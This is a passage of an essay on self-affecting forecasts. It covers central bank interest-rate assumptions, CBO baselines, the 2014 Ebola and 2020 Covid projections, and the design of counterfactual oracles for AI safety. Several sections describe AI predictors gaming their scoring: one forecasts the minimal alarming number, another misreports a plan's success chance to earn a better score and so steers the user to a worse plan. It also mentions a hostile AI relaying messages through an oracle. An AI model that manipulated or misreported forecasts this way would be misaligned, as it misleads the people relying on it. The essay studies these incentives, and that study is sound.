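| Current-law baseline | Most tax and spending laws | Measure what a new law would cost or save | Remove the effects of later laws, then compare |

The constant-rate projection is the easiest to interpret. If it shows inflation at 4% and the target is 2%, the bank probably needs to raise rates. The European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank assumed constant rates in their projections until the mid-2000s. But people rarely expect rates to stay constant when inflation is heading for 4%, so it is unclear what the projection should assume about their expectations.

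Jordi Galí made this objection precise in 2011. As Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld report, he showed that a single path for interest rates is compatible with several forecasts, depending on the rule the bank is following. In a simple textbook model, the interest rate equals the real return on savings plus the inflation people expect next year. If the bank holds its rate at 3% and the real return is 1%, people must expect inflation of 2% next year. This year's inflation doesn't appear in the equation, so it could be 2% or 4%. To determine which, a forecaster has to know how people think the bank would react to each, and that can't be worked out from a constant rate.

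Forecasters often get a single answer by assuming that each quarter the bank surprises everyone just enough to keep the rate where it is. This is reasonable for a small departure from normal policy. But if the bank would normally be raising rates steadily, it would have to repeat the same surprise every quarter, and people would presumably begin to expect it.

A projection based on the market path avoids an obviously unrealistic assumption, and the bank doesn't have to reveal its plans. If the projection shows inflation at 1.5% in two years, below the 2% target, readers can infer that the bank thinks investors expect rates that are too high. Investors then lower their expectations, so the projection is based on a path they no longer expect. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, notes that publishing such a forecast can make it "immediately out of date". If the bank also set rates according to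 what investors expected, neither side would be adding information. Bernanke (2004), in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, warns that trying to meet the market's expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors".

Norway's central bank, the Riksbank and the Federal Reserve instead publish projections based on their own expected rates. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford calls public discussion of such projections a critical part of how the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand justify their decisions. Galí also preferred this approach because he saw little reason for a bank to base its projections on a rule it doesn't follow. The main worry is that the public will take the published path as a promise. The economist Charles Goodhart therefore called the market path "a brilliant compromise".

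In its baseline, the CBO generally assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary ones expire on schedule. For example, many of the 2017 income tax cuts were due to end after 2025, so the baseline included the extra revenue from their expiry, even though many politicians wanted to keep them. Congress extended the cuts in July 2025. If the CBO had assumed an extension, extending them would have appeared to cost almost nothing. A baseline that includes the likely response doesn't show what that response costs, much as a 2% inflation forecast doesn't show how much work the central bank has to do.

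### Does the interest-rate assumption affect accuracy?

In theory, projections based on the bank's own interest-rate path should be the most accurate and constant-rate projections the least. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested this with forecasts from the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank, which both publish projections under the constant-rate and market-path assumptions. Neither bank published a projection based on its own path, so they approximated one for the Bank of England. They found almost no statistically significant differences in accuracy for inflation, economic growth or interest rates.

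This probably means other errors are much larger. Suppose a forecast typically misses inflation by one point for unrelated reasons, and assuming an unrealistic interest rate adds an independent error of 0.2 points. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.04, so the typical miss grows by only 2%. Detecting that increase would take a very long run of forecasts.

This result is less reassuring for a policymaker than it sounds. Two forecasts can be about equally accurate on average and still call for different actions, because only one includes the planned response. In the example, the 4% and 3% forecasts differ by one point of inflation, which the bank might forget to remove.

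### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

The Bank of England's main forecast has long assumed that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. In 2023 the Bank asked Bernanke to review its forecasting, after inflation had risen far above its predictions. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. The most urgent of his 12 recommendations was to modernize the Bank's software and models.

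Bernanke also objected to the role of the central forecast, which the Bank presents as its main projection. If the committee that sets interest rates disagrees with the market path, the forecast doesn't fully reflect what the members expect. He advised the Bank to give this forecast less prominence and to publish alternative scenarios alongside it, including some that compare different policies. He left open whether the committee should publish its own path for rates, because that would be such a consequential change.

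The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review. Two years later, Taylor (2026), a member of its rate-setting committee, said in the speech *Central reservations* that the Bank had given less emphasis to its central forecast and more to scenarios, and had published its first Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026.

That report shows how much work it takes to score a projection that rests on assumptions. Inflation peaked in late 2022, far above the Bank's August 2021 forecast. To find out why, staff put the actual paths of interest rates, energy prices, exchange rates and government budgets into the models they had used in 2021. Much of the error came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and from other global factors. Taylor thinks it would be strange to call this a failure of forecasting, since nobody knew those prices in advance. But the exercise can't fully show that the models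 were sound, because it uses them to work out how much inflation the energy prices should have caused.

In April 2026 the Bank of England went further than Bernanke proposed and published no central forecast. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) instead set out three scenarios, because war in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain. In the mildest, according to Reuters (2026), energy prices follow the paths that futures markets imply, households cut spending sharply, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% before falling to just below 2%. The only recent precedent for dropping the central forecast was in May 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic.

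Taylor argues that the central forecast should stay, because scenarios come without probabilities and can't replace a view of what is most likely. But he says the market path has predicted British and American interest rates very poorly for 20 years. Investors often demand extra return for the risk of lending for longer, so market rates can be higher than the rates they expect the Bank to set.

In Taylor's account, this distorted the Bank's forecasts from 2024 onwards. The market path was tight enough to push projected inflation below 2%, and the published forecasts were near the target only because they implied future boosts to demand. Those boosts never arrived, and for a year the Bank kept revising its inflation forecasts down and its unemployment forecasts up. Readers also had to work out, from a forecast based on one path, what different path the committee had in mind, which he calls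 a "convoluted fixed-point problem". In June 2026 he was still urging the Bank to consider modelling the path of rates itself, as some other central banks do.

### Where an unread-world answer fits

The official projection based on the bank's own path is the closest to an unread-world answer. Both the projection and the answer forecast what the bank will really do, so a program can compare either with the outcome without first correcting for changes in policy. An oracle asked about the US deficit would likewise include the tax cuts that Congress was likely to extend, so its answer could differ a lot from the CBO's baseline.

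The main difference is when the forecaster stops counting responses. A bank that publishes its own path can see its staff's projection, change its plans, and ask for a new projection until one shows inflation returning to target. In the example, that projection would be close to 2%. The unread-world answer, 3%, is more like the first draft, made before anyone has reacted to it. It equals a constant-rate projection only if the bank would have left rates alone without the oracle and people's expectations match those the forecasters assumed. Galí's objection doesn't apply to the unread-world answer, because the bank's rule and people's expectations are whatever they really are after an erasure, so nobody has to invent them.

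This comparison assumes that erasure lasts long enough. Suppose that every quarter the oracle forecasts inflation two years ahead, and the machine hides only this quarter's answer. The bank will read another forecast three months later and do most of what it would have done, slightly late. The correct forecast for the world where this quarter's answer goes unread might then be 2.2% instead of 3%, and most of the circularity would return.

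To avoid this, a single draw would have to hide all of the oracle's inflation forecasts for the full two years. With a one in ten chance of erasure, the bank would get one scored two-year period about every 20 years, and would have to set rates throughout that period without its best forecaster. Erasure is much more practical for forecasts of next month's inflation, but a central bank can do very little to change inflation that soon.

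## Warnings of epidemics and other disasters

A central bank that reads a forecast of high inflation tries to stop it from coming true, and a health ministry that reads a forecast of a deadly epidemic has even more reason to do so. This is why Holtman, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, wants answers about future risks to be "self-negating prophecies". Zezulka and Genin agree, and add that people usually want predictions of low risk to be self-fulfilling.

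Suppose a flood will kill 500 people in a valley if nobody warns them, and 5 if they leave in time. They leave only if they read a forecast of more than 50 deaths. As with the company facing bankruptcy, no published forecast can be accurate. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would score best by forecasting 51, the lowest number that makes people leave. A counterfactual oracle answers 500, and people who read that answer leave.

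This is about as good as the case for unread-world answers gets. It depends on nobody else warning the valley.

### Reactions that would have happened anyway

People rarely need one particular forecast to notice an epidemic. They hear about deaths and stay at home, hospitals issue warnings, and other forecasters publish their own numbers. A projection that assumes no response leaves all of this out, but a prediction about a world where the answer goes unread leaves out only the reactions to the answer itself.

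Suppose a city has 5,000 hospital beds. An epidemic would put 10,000 people in hospital at its peak if nobody reacted, but worried residents and the city's existing plans would reduce this to 7,000. The no-response projection is therefore 10,000, while the prediction for a world where the answer goes unread is 7,000. To have enough beds, the health department needs extra measures that lower the peak by another 2,000.

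Confusing the two numbers leads to the same mistakes as in the central bank's case. If a department mistakes the 10,000 for an unread-world answer, it will try to reduce the number of patients by 5,000 instead of 2,000, with restrictions two and a half times as strong as needed. If it mistakes the 7,000 for a no-response projection, it will expect the usual reactions to reduce the number by another 3,000 and do nothing more, so 7,000 patients will need beds when only 5,000 are available.

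Another weakness of the lower number is that it depends partly on fear. If the department publishes it and residents find it reassuring, they may go out more, which would move the peak back towards 10,000. Similarly, asthma made pneumonia look less deadly because the prediction included the effect of the care that doctors usually gave.

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing separate forecasts for a society that responds and one that doesn't. It suggests that experts might prefer to publish only the alarming one. Climate scientists, for example, may worry that a forecast that allows for new policies and technologies will calm the people whose alarm is driving those changes. The researcher Stefan Schubert calls the tendency to underestimate such adaptation "sleepwalk bias". The post also suggests that part of the disagreement about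 the risks of AI arises because some forecasters silently assume strict regulation and others assume none.

### The Ebola projection of September 2014

In late September 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 4,835 Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola* (2014). That week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The larger figure was about 14% of their combined population.

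The projection came from a spreadsheet that moved people day by day from susceptible to infected, infectious and recovered. To correct for unreported cases, the researchers compared the number of occupied hospital beds in the model with experts' estimates of the real number, and arrived at a factor of 2.5. Total cases were doubling about every 20 days, and at that rate a few thousand cases become several hundred thousand in four months.

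Meltzer and colleagues assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials. This assumption is slightly milder than no response at all, because it includes the efforts already under way. About 10% of patients were in treatment units, and another 8% were in homes or other places where they were less likely to infect people.

They also forecast what would happen if officials acted. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safer settings by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In another set of scenarios, if officials began moving patients into treatment units on 23 September, the epidemic would peak at 1,335 new cases a day. A one-month delay would raise the peak to 4,178, and a two-month delay would lead to 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January. These numbers were more useful than the 1.4 million figure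 to someone deciding how quickly to build treatment units.

The press emphasized the projection of 1.4 million cases. The headline of International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) called it a prediction, but the article described it as a worst case and reported that the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic that it wouldn't come true. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as the United States and international organizations delivered the help they had recently promised. They also suggested that projecting only about three months ahead might be better, because people could change their behaviour.

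By 20 January the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000 cases, and by the end of the epidemic about 25,000. As a forecast, 550,000 was more than 25 times too high. But this comparison can't show whether it was a good projection, because people did change their behaviour and governments did send help.

The size of the projection's effect is also unclear. Donors had announced major commitments before the CDC published the projection, though officials may have seen earlier versions. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October, before the first treatment unit built by American troops opened in November. Liberians' own precautions, including safer burials, probably caused much of the early decline, and the projection had assumed these would not occur.

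A counterfactual oracle asked the same question that week would have taken into account the promised help and at least some of these precautions. Its answer would probably have been in the tens of thousands, which would have been far more accurate. But that number would have been low partly because help was coming, and an official could have read it as a reason to send less.

### Report 9

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, gave Imperial College London's projections for Covid-19 in Great Britain and the United States. The program simulated individual people who could infect each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the main version, each case infected an average of 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic, and 0.9% of infected people died.

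The researchers projected that, if nobody reacted, the virus would infect 81% of both populations and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The projection assumed no government controls and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a scenario the researchers described as unlikely. They compared it with the strategies of mitigation, which slows the epidemic, and suppression, which makes case numbers fall.

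| Response in Great Britain | Projected deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times the emergency supply |
| Suppression: isolation and quarantine, with distancing for everyone and school closures whenever cases rise | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within the emergency supply |

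The suppression figures depend on how early the government closes schools and imposes distancing each time. Distancing would have to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Over about the next two years, Covid killed more than 150,000 people in Britain and nearly a million in the United States. Britain's toll was between the mitigation and suppression figures, which is unsurprising for a country that locked down late and several times. That toll is little evidence of whether 510,000 people would have died if nobody had reacted.

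Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policymaking in the UK and other countries in the preceding weeks. The British government announced voluntary restrictions on the day they published, and a mandatory lockdown a week later. But it is hard to credit these measures to one report. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) describes a leaked paper of 9 March in which Steven Riley, also at Imperial, urged the government to abandon mitigation. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought, and that the virus could overwhelm hospitals even if its spread was slowed.

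If nobody had read Report 9 on 16 March, Britain would probably still have locked down, perhaps a few days later. A prediction about a world where the report went unread would then have been much closer to the real death toll than to 510,000 deaths. Erasing every similar paper since February might have made the predicted toll much higher. Such a prediction about an epidemic therefore depends on exactly which warnings the machine hides.

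### When a worst case fails to alarm anyone

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is an independent public inquiry into Britain's response to the pandemic. In November 2025 its chair, Hallett, summed up that response as "too little, too late" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland wasted all of February 2020, even though they all knew that in the "reasonable worst case" up to 80% of people would catch the virus and a very large number would die.

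A frightening projection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, suggests one reason. British planners prepared for a reasonable worst case, which officials regard as unlikely almost by definition. In March 2020 the government's scientific advisers adopted Imperial's estimate of the death rate as their worst case, although Imperial's modellers were using it as their main estimate. Ferguson thinks this may have contributed to the government's gradual approach. Advisers considered a paper by Imperial College (2020) on 5 March, and the government's web page for it carries a warning against treating worst-case results as a forecast of what is most likely.

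Ferguson would rather have governments prepare for a range of severities and discard options as data arrive. Hallett also recommends planning for multiple scenarios. Ferguson adds that nobody formally compared the harm from overreacting with the harm from underreacting. The owner of the failing company used that kind of comparison to decide when a rescue was worth paying for.

In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, the statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue that official communication tended to overplay the risk from Covid and underplay the risks from the measures against it. Hallett rejects the view that the March lockdown was a mistake but accepts that the governments didn't examine its wider harms seriously enough.

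### Scoring a warning that people heeded

In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall within 40 days. The inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. Anyone who knew only the prediction and the outcome would conclude that Jonah was a bad prophet.

An invented example shows how little heeded warnings can tell us about a forecaster's skill. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be good or poor. If nobody took precautions, disaster would follow 80% of a good forecaster's warnings and 10% of a poor one's. Precautions prevent 95% of disasters. If people heed every warning, no disaster follows 96% of the good forecaster's warnings and 99.5% of the poor one's. The two records are almost the same, and the slight difference favours the poor forecaster. After ten heeded warnings and no disasters, the chance that your forecaster is good falls from 50% to 41%.

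A single warning that nobody acts on is much more informative. If the disaster happens, the chance that the forecaster is good rises from 50% to 89%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 18%.

Most people won't do this calculation. They will remember ten warnings and no disasters, and may ignore the eleventh. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to tone down their warnings, and politicians who pay for precautions can look wasteful because the precautions worked.

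Evidence from places that didn't act, or stopped acting, can help to distinguish a heeded warning from a false alarm. Ferguson and colleagues cite research on the 1918 flu pandemic, in which American cities that intervened early had lower death rates overall, but infections rebounded when they lifted their controls. Hallett notes that a one-week lapse in restrictions in Northern Ireland in 2020 coincided with a 25% increase in cases. Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of acting, since places that don't act may differ in other ways, and their residents may take precautions without a government order.

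Timing can also help show whether a measure caused a fall in cases. Measures against Covid took two to three weeks to affect hospital figures, so any earlier fall must have had another cause. Similarly, Liberia's cases fell before the American treatment units opened, which is evidence that the units did not cause that fall.

Researchers can also check a projection's inputs without waiting for the disaster. Meltzer and colleagues fitted their model to data up to late August and compared it with data from roughly the next two weeks. The model gave 2,618 cases for Liberia, where officials had reported 2,407, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone, where they had reported 1,620. This supports the estimated growth rate but not the assumption that growth would continue for four more months. For Report 9, Ferguson later estimated that British infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March,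 and told the Inquiry that the report had covered this range. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files that reproduce the report's tables, along with a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme for independently rerunning published code. Rerunning the code can catch a calculation error but can't show whether the assumptions were right.

Even with all this evidence, it is easy to misdescribe the hypothetical world being compared with the real one. The Inquiry stated in its summary that modelling "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty of the figure. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson that the model had moved both the lockdown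 and the earlier voluntary measures forward by a week, so the 23,000 wasn't the effect of the lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepting that "established" was too definite but keeping the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

### The warning nobody received

Erasing a forecast makes it easy to score, because nobody can react to it. If the oracle forecasts 500 deaths in the valley, the machine hides the forecast, and 480 people die, the oracle was nearly right. But almost all of those people died while the machine held a warning that could have saved them.

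This is a serious objection to the design, because the more good a warning would have done if someone had read it, the more harm it does to erase it.

The expected loss is the probability of erasure multiplied by the benefit of the warning. If a single warning would have brought Britain's measures forward by a week in March 2020, and the figure of 23,000 deaths is roughly right, a one in ten chance of erasing the warning would have led to 2,300 deaths on average, and a one in a thousand chance would have led to 23. But pandemics are rare, so at one in a thousand the machine would almost certainly never score a pandemic forecast.

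The chance of erasure can safely depend on the question but not on the answer. If the machine never erased forecasts above, say, 100 deaths, to make sure that people saw them, those forecasts would always receive a reward of zero. When the score is the negative squared error, zero is the highest possible reward, so the oracle would raise the alarm every time. Adding a constant to make typical scores positive would instead lead the oracle to avoid raising the alarm, even before a catastrophe.

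Users could therefore erase many forecasts of minor events, such as next week's flu admissions in one town, and very few forecasts of catastrophes. The chance of erasing a catastrophe forecast would still have to be above zero. This is probably the most practical reply, but it works only if skill at predicting ordinary flu carries over to a new virus.

Another option is to hide answers only briefly. In the CDC's scenarios, each 30-day delay roughly tripled the peak in daily Ebola cases, which implies an increase of nearly 30% for a one-week delay. That harm is smaller but still large, and hiding an answer for a week can produce a clean score only for a forecast of that week.

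Defenders can also point out that with a one in a thousand chance of erasure, people would miss only one in a thousand of the oracle's warnings, and the oracle would have no incentive to manipulate them. This is a good trade if the alternative is no oracle, or one that benefits from steering its readers, but not if human forecasters, or an AI trained in some other way, could give equally good warnings without hiding any.

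Holtman's own version of the oracle chooses the answer that would best predict events in an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen. In the real world, it always shows people the answer. To learn how people behave without the answer, it could study past occasions when they received answers to unrelated questions. Nobody would miss a warning, but if the oracle forecast an epidemic and people prevented it, checking the forecast would be as hard as checking the CDC's projection of 550,000 cases.

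## What people do when the answer is erased

People who ask an oracle a question and get no answer know that the machine erased it. They may ask again, consult another forecaster or put off their decision. The counterfactual oracle's answer reflects whatever they do, because E(F|E) forecasts what actually happens after an erasure. Users can therefore spoil the answers they read by acting carelessly after the rare erasures. Planning in advance what to do after an erasure can make the answers much more useful for decisions.

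### Asking again

Suppose the owner of company number 20, from the 26-company experiment, asks a backup oracle the same question whenever the machine erases the main oracle's answer. Let E₁ be the erasure of the main oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the backup's. The owner wants to know E(F|E₁, E₂), the profit if nobody sees any forecast, which is 6. But the main oracle reports E(F|E₁), and after E₁ the public nearly always reads the backup's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

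The experiment's formula gives the size of the error. The owner uses the backup only after E₁, so the backup earns a reward only when nobody has any forecast, and it answers 6. When the public reads this, the profit rises to 7.8. If each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure, the main oracle answers

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78.

A third oracle, kept in case the machine erases the backup's answer too, would raise the main oracle's answer to about 8.86. Each further oracle would move it closer to 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. Rubi and Johannes describe the general process, in which every extra oracle adds a round of prediction until the answer reaches a self-consistent forecast or the computing power runs out.

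The result can be much worse than a forecast that is somewhat too high. In Heitzig's example, investors read an oracle's forecast of a start-up's chance of success, which is 40% without a published forecast. By Heitzig's formula, publishing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, publishing 31% lowers it to 23%, and the decline continues towards 10%, a self-consistent forecast because publishing it leaves the chance at 10%. A forecast of 90% would also be self-consistent, but a chain that starts at 40% never reaches it. A founder with several backup oracles would therefore read a bleak forecast about a company with middling prospects.

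For questions where a higher forecast leads smoothly to a higher outcome, Heitzig proposes answering with the whole range from the unread-world answer to the point where repeated asking ends. This also requires that people who read a range never react more strongly than they would to some single number in it. The range for company number 20 would be 6 to 10.5.

Users can also make this mistake by rephrasing a question or splitting it up, which Rubi and Johannes expect them to do because they want answers to all their questions. For example, an owner whose profit forecast was erased can ask for next year's sales and costs, and subtract. To prevent this, one random draw has to cover every question on a topic until the outcome is known. One suggestion in the comments under *Contest* is to stop using oracles for N days after the machine erases an N-day forecast, and to compensate clients from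 "erasure insurance".

### Oracles that predict each other's effects

Users who follow these rules can still get a distorted answer if someone else has an oracle. In Rubi and Johannes's scenario, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When the machine hides OpenAI's forecast, people still read DeepMind's, and vice versa.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a chip costs $100 if nobody publishes a forecast. If buyers read a forecast of o dollars, they stockpile chips, and the price becomes 55 + 0.5o. A single counterfactual oracle answers $100, and the price rises to $105. With two oracles, each predicts the price that follows from the other's forecast, so their answers a and b satisfy

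a = 55 + 0.5b and b = 55 + 0.5a.

The only solution is $110 for both oracles, which is the self-consistent forecast. Neither oracle gains anything by influencing buyers, but together they publish the same number as an oracle designed for self-consistency.

Forecasts that aren't self-consistent can also be stable in this situation, although Rubi and Johannes write that only self-consistent ones are. The managers with a sales target sell 105 units if they read a forecast below 100, and 90 units otherwise. If one oracle answers 105 and the other 90, each has correctly predicted what happens when the managers read only the other's forecast. Both oracles score perfectly on erased answers, but managers who read both get contradictory advice.

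Two firms could solve the problem by sharing one draw that hides both forecasts. But competitors may not agree to this, and the draw would have to cover everyone whose forecasts people take seriously. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a hidden answer can still have effects if other AI systems can work out what it would have been. They see no clean solution, and conclude that the prediction probably has to be about a world with no powerful AI.

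### Imagining a world without oracles

If only one particular oracle didn't exist, people would still want the answer, so they would build another oracle and ask it. Rubi and Johannes therefore consider a world where nobody can build an oracle. This removes the influence of other oracles' forecasts, but that world is so different from ours that some answers about it are useless. Forecasting the research people would do in a world without AI might still help with AI safety. Forecasting their policies, however, wouldn't help anyone trying to delay very capable AI, because people in that world would have no reason to adopt policies for delaying it.

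Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict a world without oracles. A machine can hide an answer, but it can't observe what would happen in that world. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since simple trading programs can cause a crash and people can inflate a bubble without technical help.

A developer might instead describe the imaginary world to a system that has already learned to predict text, and ask it to continue from there. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if people in that world have a powerful predictor and strangely ignore it, the system may infer an equally strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI having taken over. They think it is better for people to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, since this gives them an ordinary reason to ignore it. The system's prediction might still reflect the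 possibility that someone had tampered with the generator. The people in the predicted world might also take such an unlikely draw as evidence that they were in a simulation, and behave differently.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also warns that if a premise contradicts the training data outright, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer can look valid. The paper suggests asking another copy of the AI whether showing people the answer could cause harm. These problems apply much less to an oracle trained on real erasures, because its training data includes examples of what people do after an answer is erased.

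Rubi and Johannes also suggest a compromise, in which people in the imaginary world read a forecast from a much simpler oracle. If the simple oracle always forecast a profit of 5 for company number 20, the main oracle would answer 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. There is only one correct answer, and people in this world have a forecast to react to. Users could train the main oracle this way by publishing the simple forecast after each erasure. But if people knew where the forecast came from, they would probably trust it less than one from the main oracle.

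### Deciding in advance what to do after an erasure

Users have more control over their own behaviour than over other people's oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors never try the treatment when the machine erases the answer, the scoring program has no result to look up, and the oracle has no incentive to give a useful answer. If the doctors commit to testing the treatment after every erasure, the best answer is the treatment's expected result. The forecast still assumes that nobody reads it, but it now describes a world where the doctors test the treatment.

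In *Contest*, Armstrong applies this idea to a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. If the machine erases the answer, the funder picks two teams at random, A and B, supports both for a year and compares their work. The funder asks the oracle which team, as team A, would most consistently outperform a random rival.

The answer can be scored with a rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke give for similar questions. The oracle names a team and a probability o that it beats its rival. If the draw picks that team as team A, the oracle's reward is 2o − o² for a win and −o² for a loss. Otherwise the reward is zero. If the true probability of winning is p, the expected reward after such a draw is 2po − o², which is largest at o = p, where it equals p². The oracle therefore does best by naming the team with the highest p, provided every team is equally likely to be drawn. If some teams were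 more likely to be drawn, the oracle could gain by naming one of them instead of the one with the highest p.

With a million teams and a 1% chance of erasure, the draw would pick the named team as team A only once in 100 million questions. It would be more practical to ask the oracle for a forecast for every team and score the forecasts for teams that the funder supports. Each erasure would then provide a scored example, but hardly ever of the same team twice, so the oracle would have to learn which features of a project predict success.

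Another proposal in the comments is to commit to writing your past self the most useful message you can, a week after any erasure, and to ask the oracle to predict that message. It could contain lottery numbers, scientific results or the locations of disasters. The same commenter then warned that if a hostile AI appeared during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would deliver a prediction of it to people in the present. Overlapping forecasts could relay such messages from much further in the future, which is another reason to stop using oracles for a while after an erasure.

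### Letting a random draw choose the action

A commitment to a single action produces a forecast for that action only. A user who has to choose among several needs one for each, because an unread-world answer otherwise mixes their results according to people's habits. A random draw can provide them all:

1. The user lists k possible actions and defines the outcome F.
2. The oracle gives k forecasts, o₁ to o_k, one for each action.
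3. A random draw decides whether to erase all of them.
4. After an erasure, another draw picks one of the actions, each with probability 1/k, and the user carries it out.
5. A program compares the outcome with the forecast for that action, and ignores the other forecasts.
6. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, and the user reads all k forecasts and chooses.

With squared error and a probability of erasure ε, the oracle's expected reward is

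−(ε/k) · Σᵢ [Var(F|E, A = i) + (E(F|E, A = i) − oᵢ)²],

where A is the action that the draw picks. Each forecast appears in only one term of the sum, so the best value of oᵢ is E(F|E, A = i), whatever the other forecasts are. The oracle can't gain by making one action look better than another, because the forecasts don't affect the draw. It has to answer before the draw, or it could fill in the other k − 1 forecasts with anything.

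The draw also fixes the problem with the asthma patients, whose risk looked low because doctors usually gave them intensive care. Because the draw doesn't depend on how sick a patient looks, the patients who get each treatment are alike on average, as in a randomized trial. The owner whose accountant had an even chance of arranging a rescue got a single forecast of a 35% risk of bankruptcy. With a commitment to decide on the rescue by coin toss, the owner would instead get separate forecasts of a 60% risk without a rescue and a 10% risk with one.

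The main drawback is slow learning. With a 1% chance of erasure and five actions, the user tries each action about once every 500 questions. Trying each one 100 times would take about 50,000 questions. An oracle that can learn from similar cases needs fewer trials of any particular action, but a user with one important decision a year can't train it this way.

Acting at random can also be expensive. In the bankruptcy example, the expected cost is $4 million with a rescue and $6 million without one, so a coin toss costs an average of $5 million, or $1 million more than the better choice. With a 1% chance of erasure, that adds an average of $10,000 per question. However, the accountant also arranged a rescue half the time, so tossing a coin costs the owner no more than erasing the forecast and letting the accountant decide.

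Some actions are too harmful to try. With the invented numbers from the pneumonia example, sending asthmatic patients home raises their risk of death from 5% to 25%. Among 1,000 such patients, a 1% chance of erasure followed by a coin toss would send about five home, causing about one extra death. No hospital should accept this when its doctors already know which option is safer. The hospital could leave "send home" out of the draw, but the program would never score the oracle's forecast for that action, so the doctors would have no reason to trust it. The method therefore suits choices between actions that all seem reasonable, such as two established treatments.

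People may also break their commitments. An owner who has promised to let a coin toss decide whether to rescue a struggling company may rescue it regardless of the result. Suppose that half of such companies have a 40% risk of bankruptcy without a rescue and the rest have an 80% risk, and that owners can tell which is which but the oracle can't. If owners of the riskier companies always arrange a rescue, only companies with a 40% risk go without one. The oracle then reports a 40% risk without a rescue, although the average across all the companies is 60%. It could make this error even before anyone had broken a promise, if it could predict that owners would. Users can make the promise harder to break by signing a contract, or by giving a trustee the money and the job of carrying out the coin toss.

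### When outsiders react to the reason for the action

A kept commitment fixes what the user does but not how other people respond. Lenders learn nothing about the company from a rescue decided by a coin toss, but if the owner read a forecast first, they may infer that the oracle expected bankruptcy and withdraw their money. The forecast of a 10% risk of bankruptcy with a rescue would then be too low.

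To rule this out, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, if at all, as Zezulka and Genin assumed. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that if a forecaster knows only which things affect which, and not how, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct action-conditional forecast exists. Such a forecast then exists even when no single forecast can come true, as in the flood example.

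An owner can get closer to this condition by keeping both the forecasts and the erasures secret. If lenders know that the owner uses an oracle but can't tell when an answer has been erased, they will assume that any rescue probably followed a forecast. They will then react to the random rescues as they do to the others, and the oracle's answer will include that reaction. This wouldn't work for a newspaper or a central bank, which can't hide whether it has published a forecast.

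### Asking an ordinary predictor and then choosing

An ordinary predictor can give action-conditional forecasts without erasures. The user asks what each action would lead to, reads the answers, takes the action that looks best and rewards the predictor for its accuracy about that action. Nobody misses a warning or has to act at random. But the forecasts now determine which forecast the user tests, and the predictor can exploit this.

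Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. Plan A succeeds with probability 50% and plan B with probability 25%, and the user picks whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the predictor reports these numbers honestly, the user picks A, and the expected score (negative squared error) is −0.25. If the predictor instead reports 20% for A, the user picks B, and the expected score is −0.19. Reporting 20% scores better because B's result is easier to predict. The user ends up with the worse plan and never discovers that the forecast for A was false, since nobody tries A.

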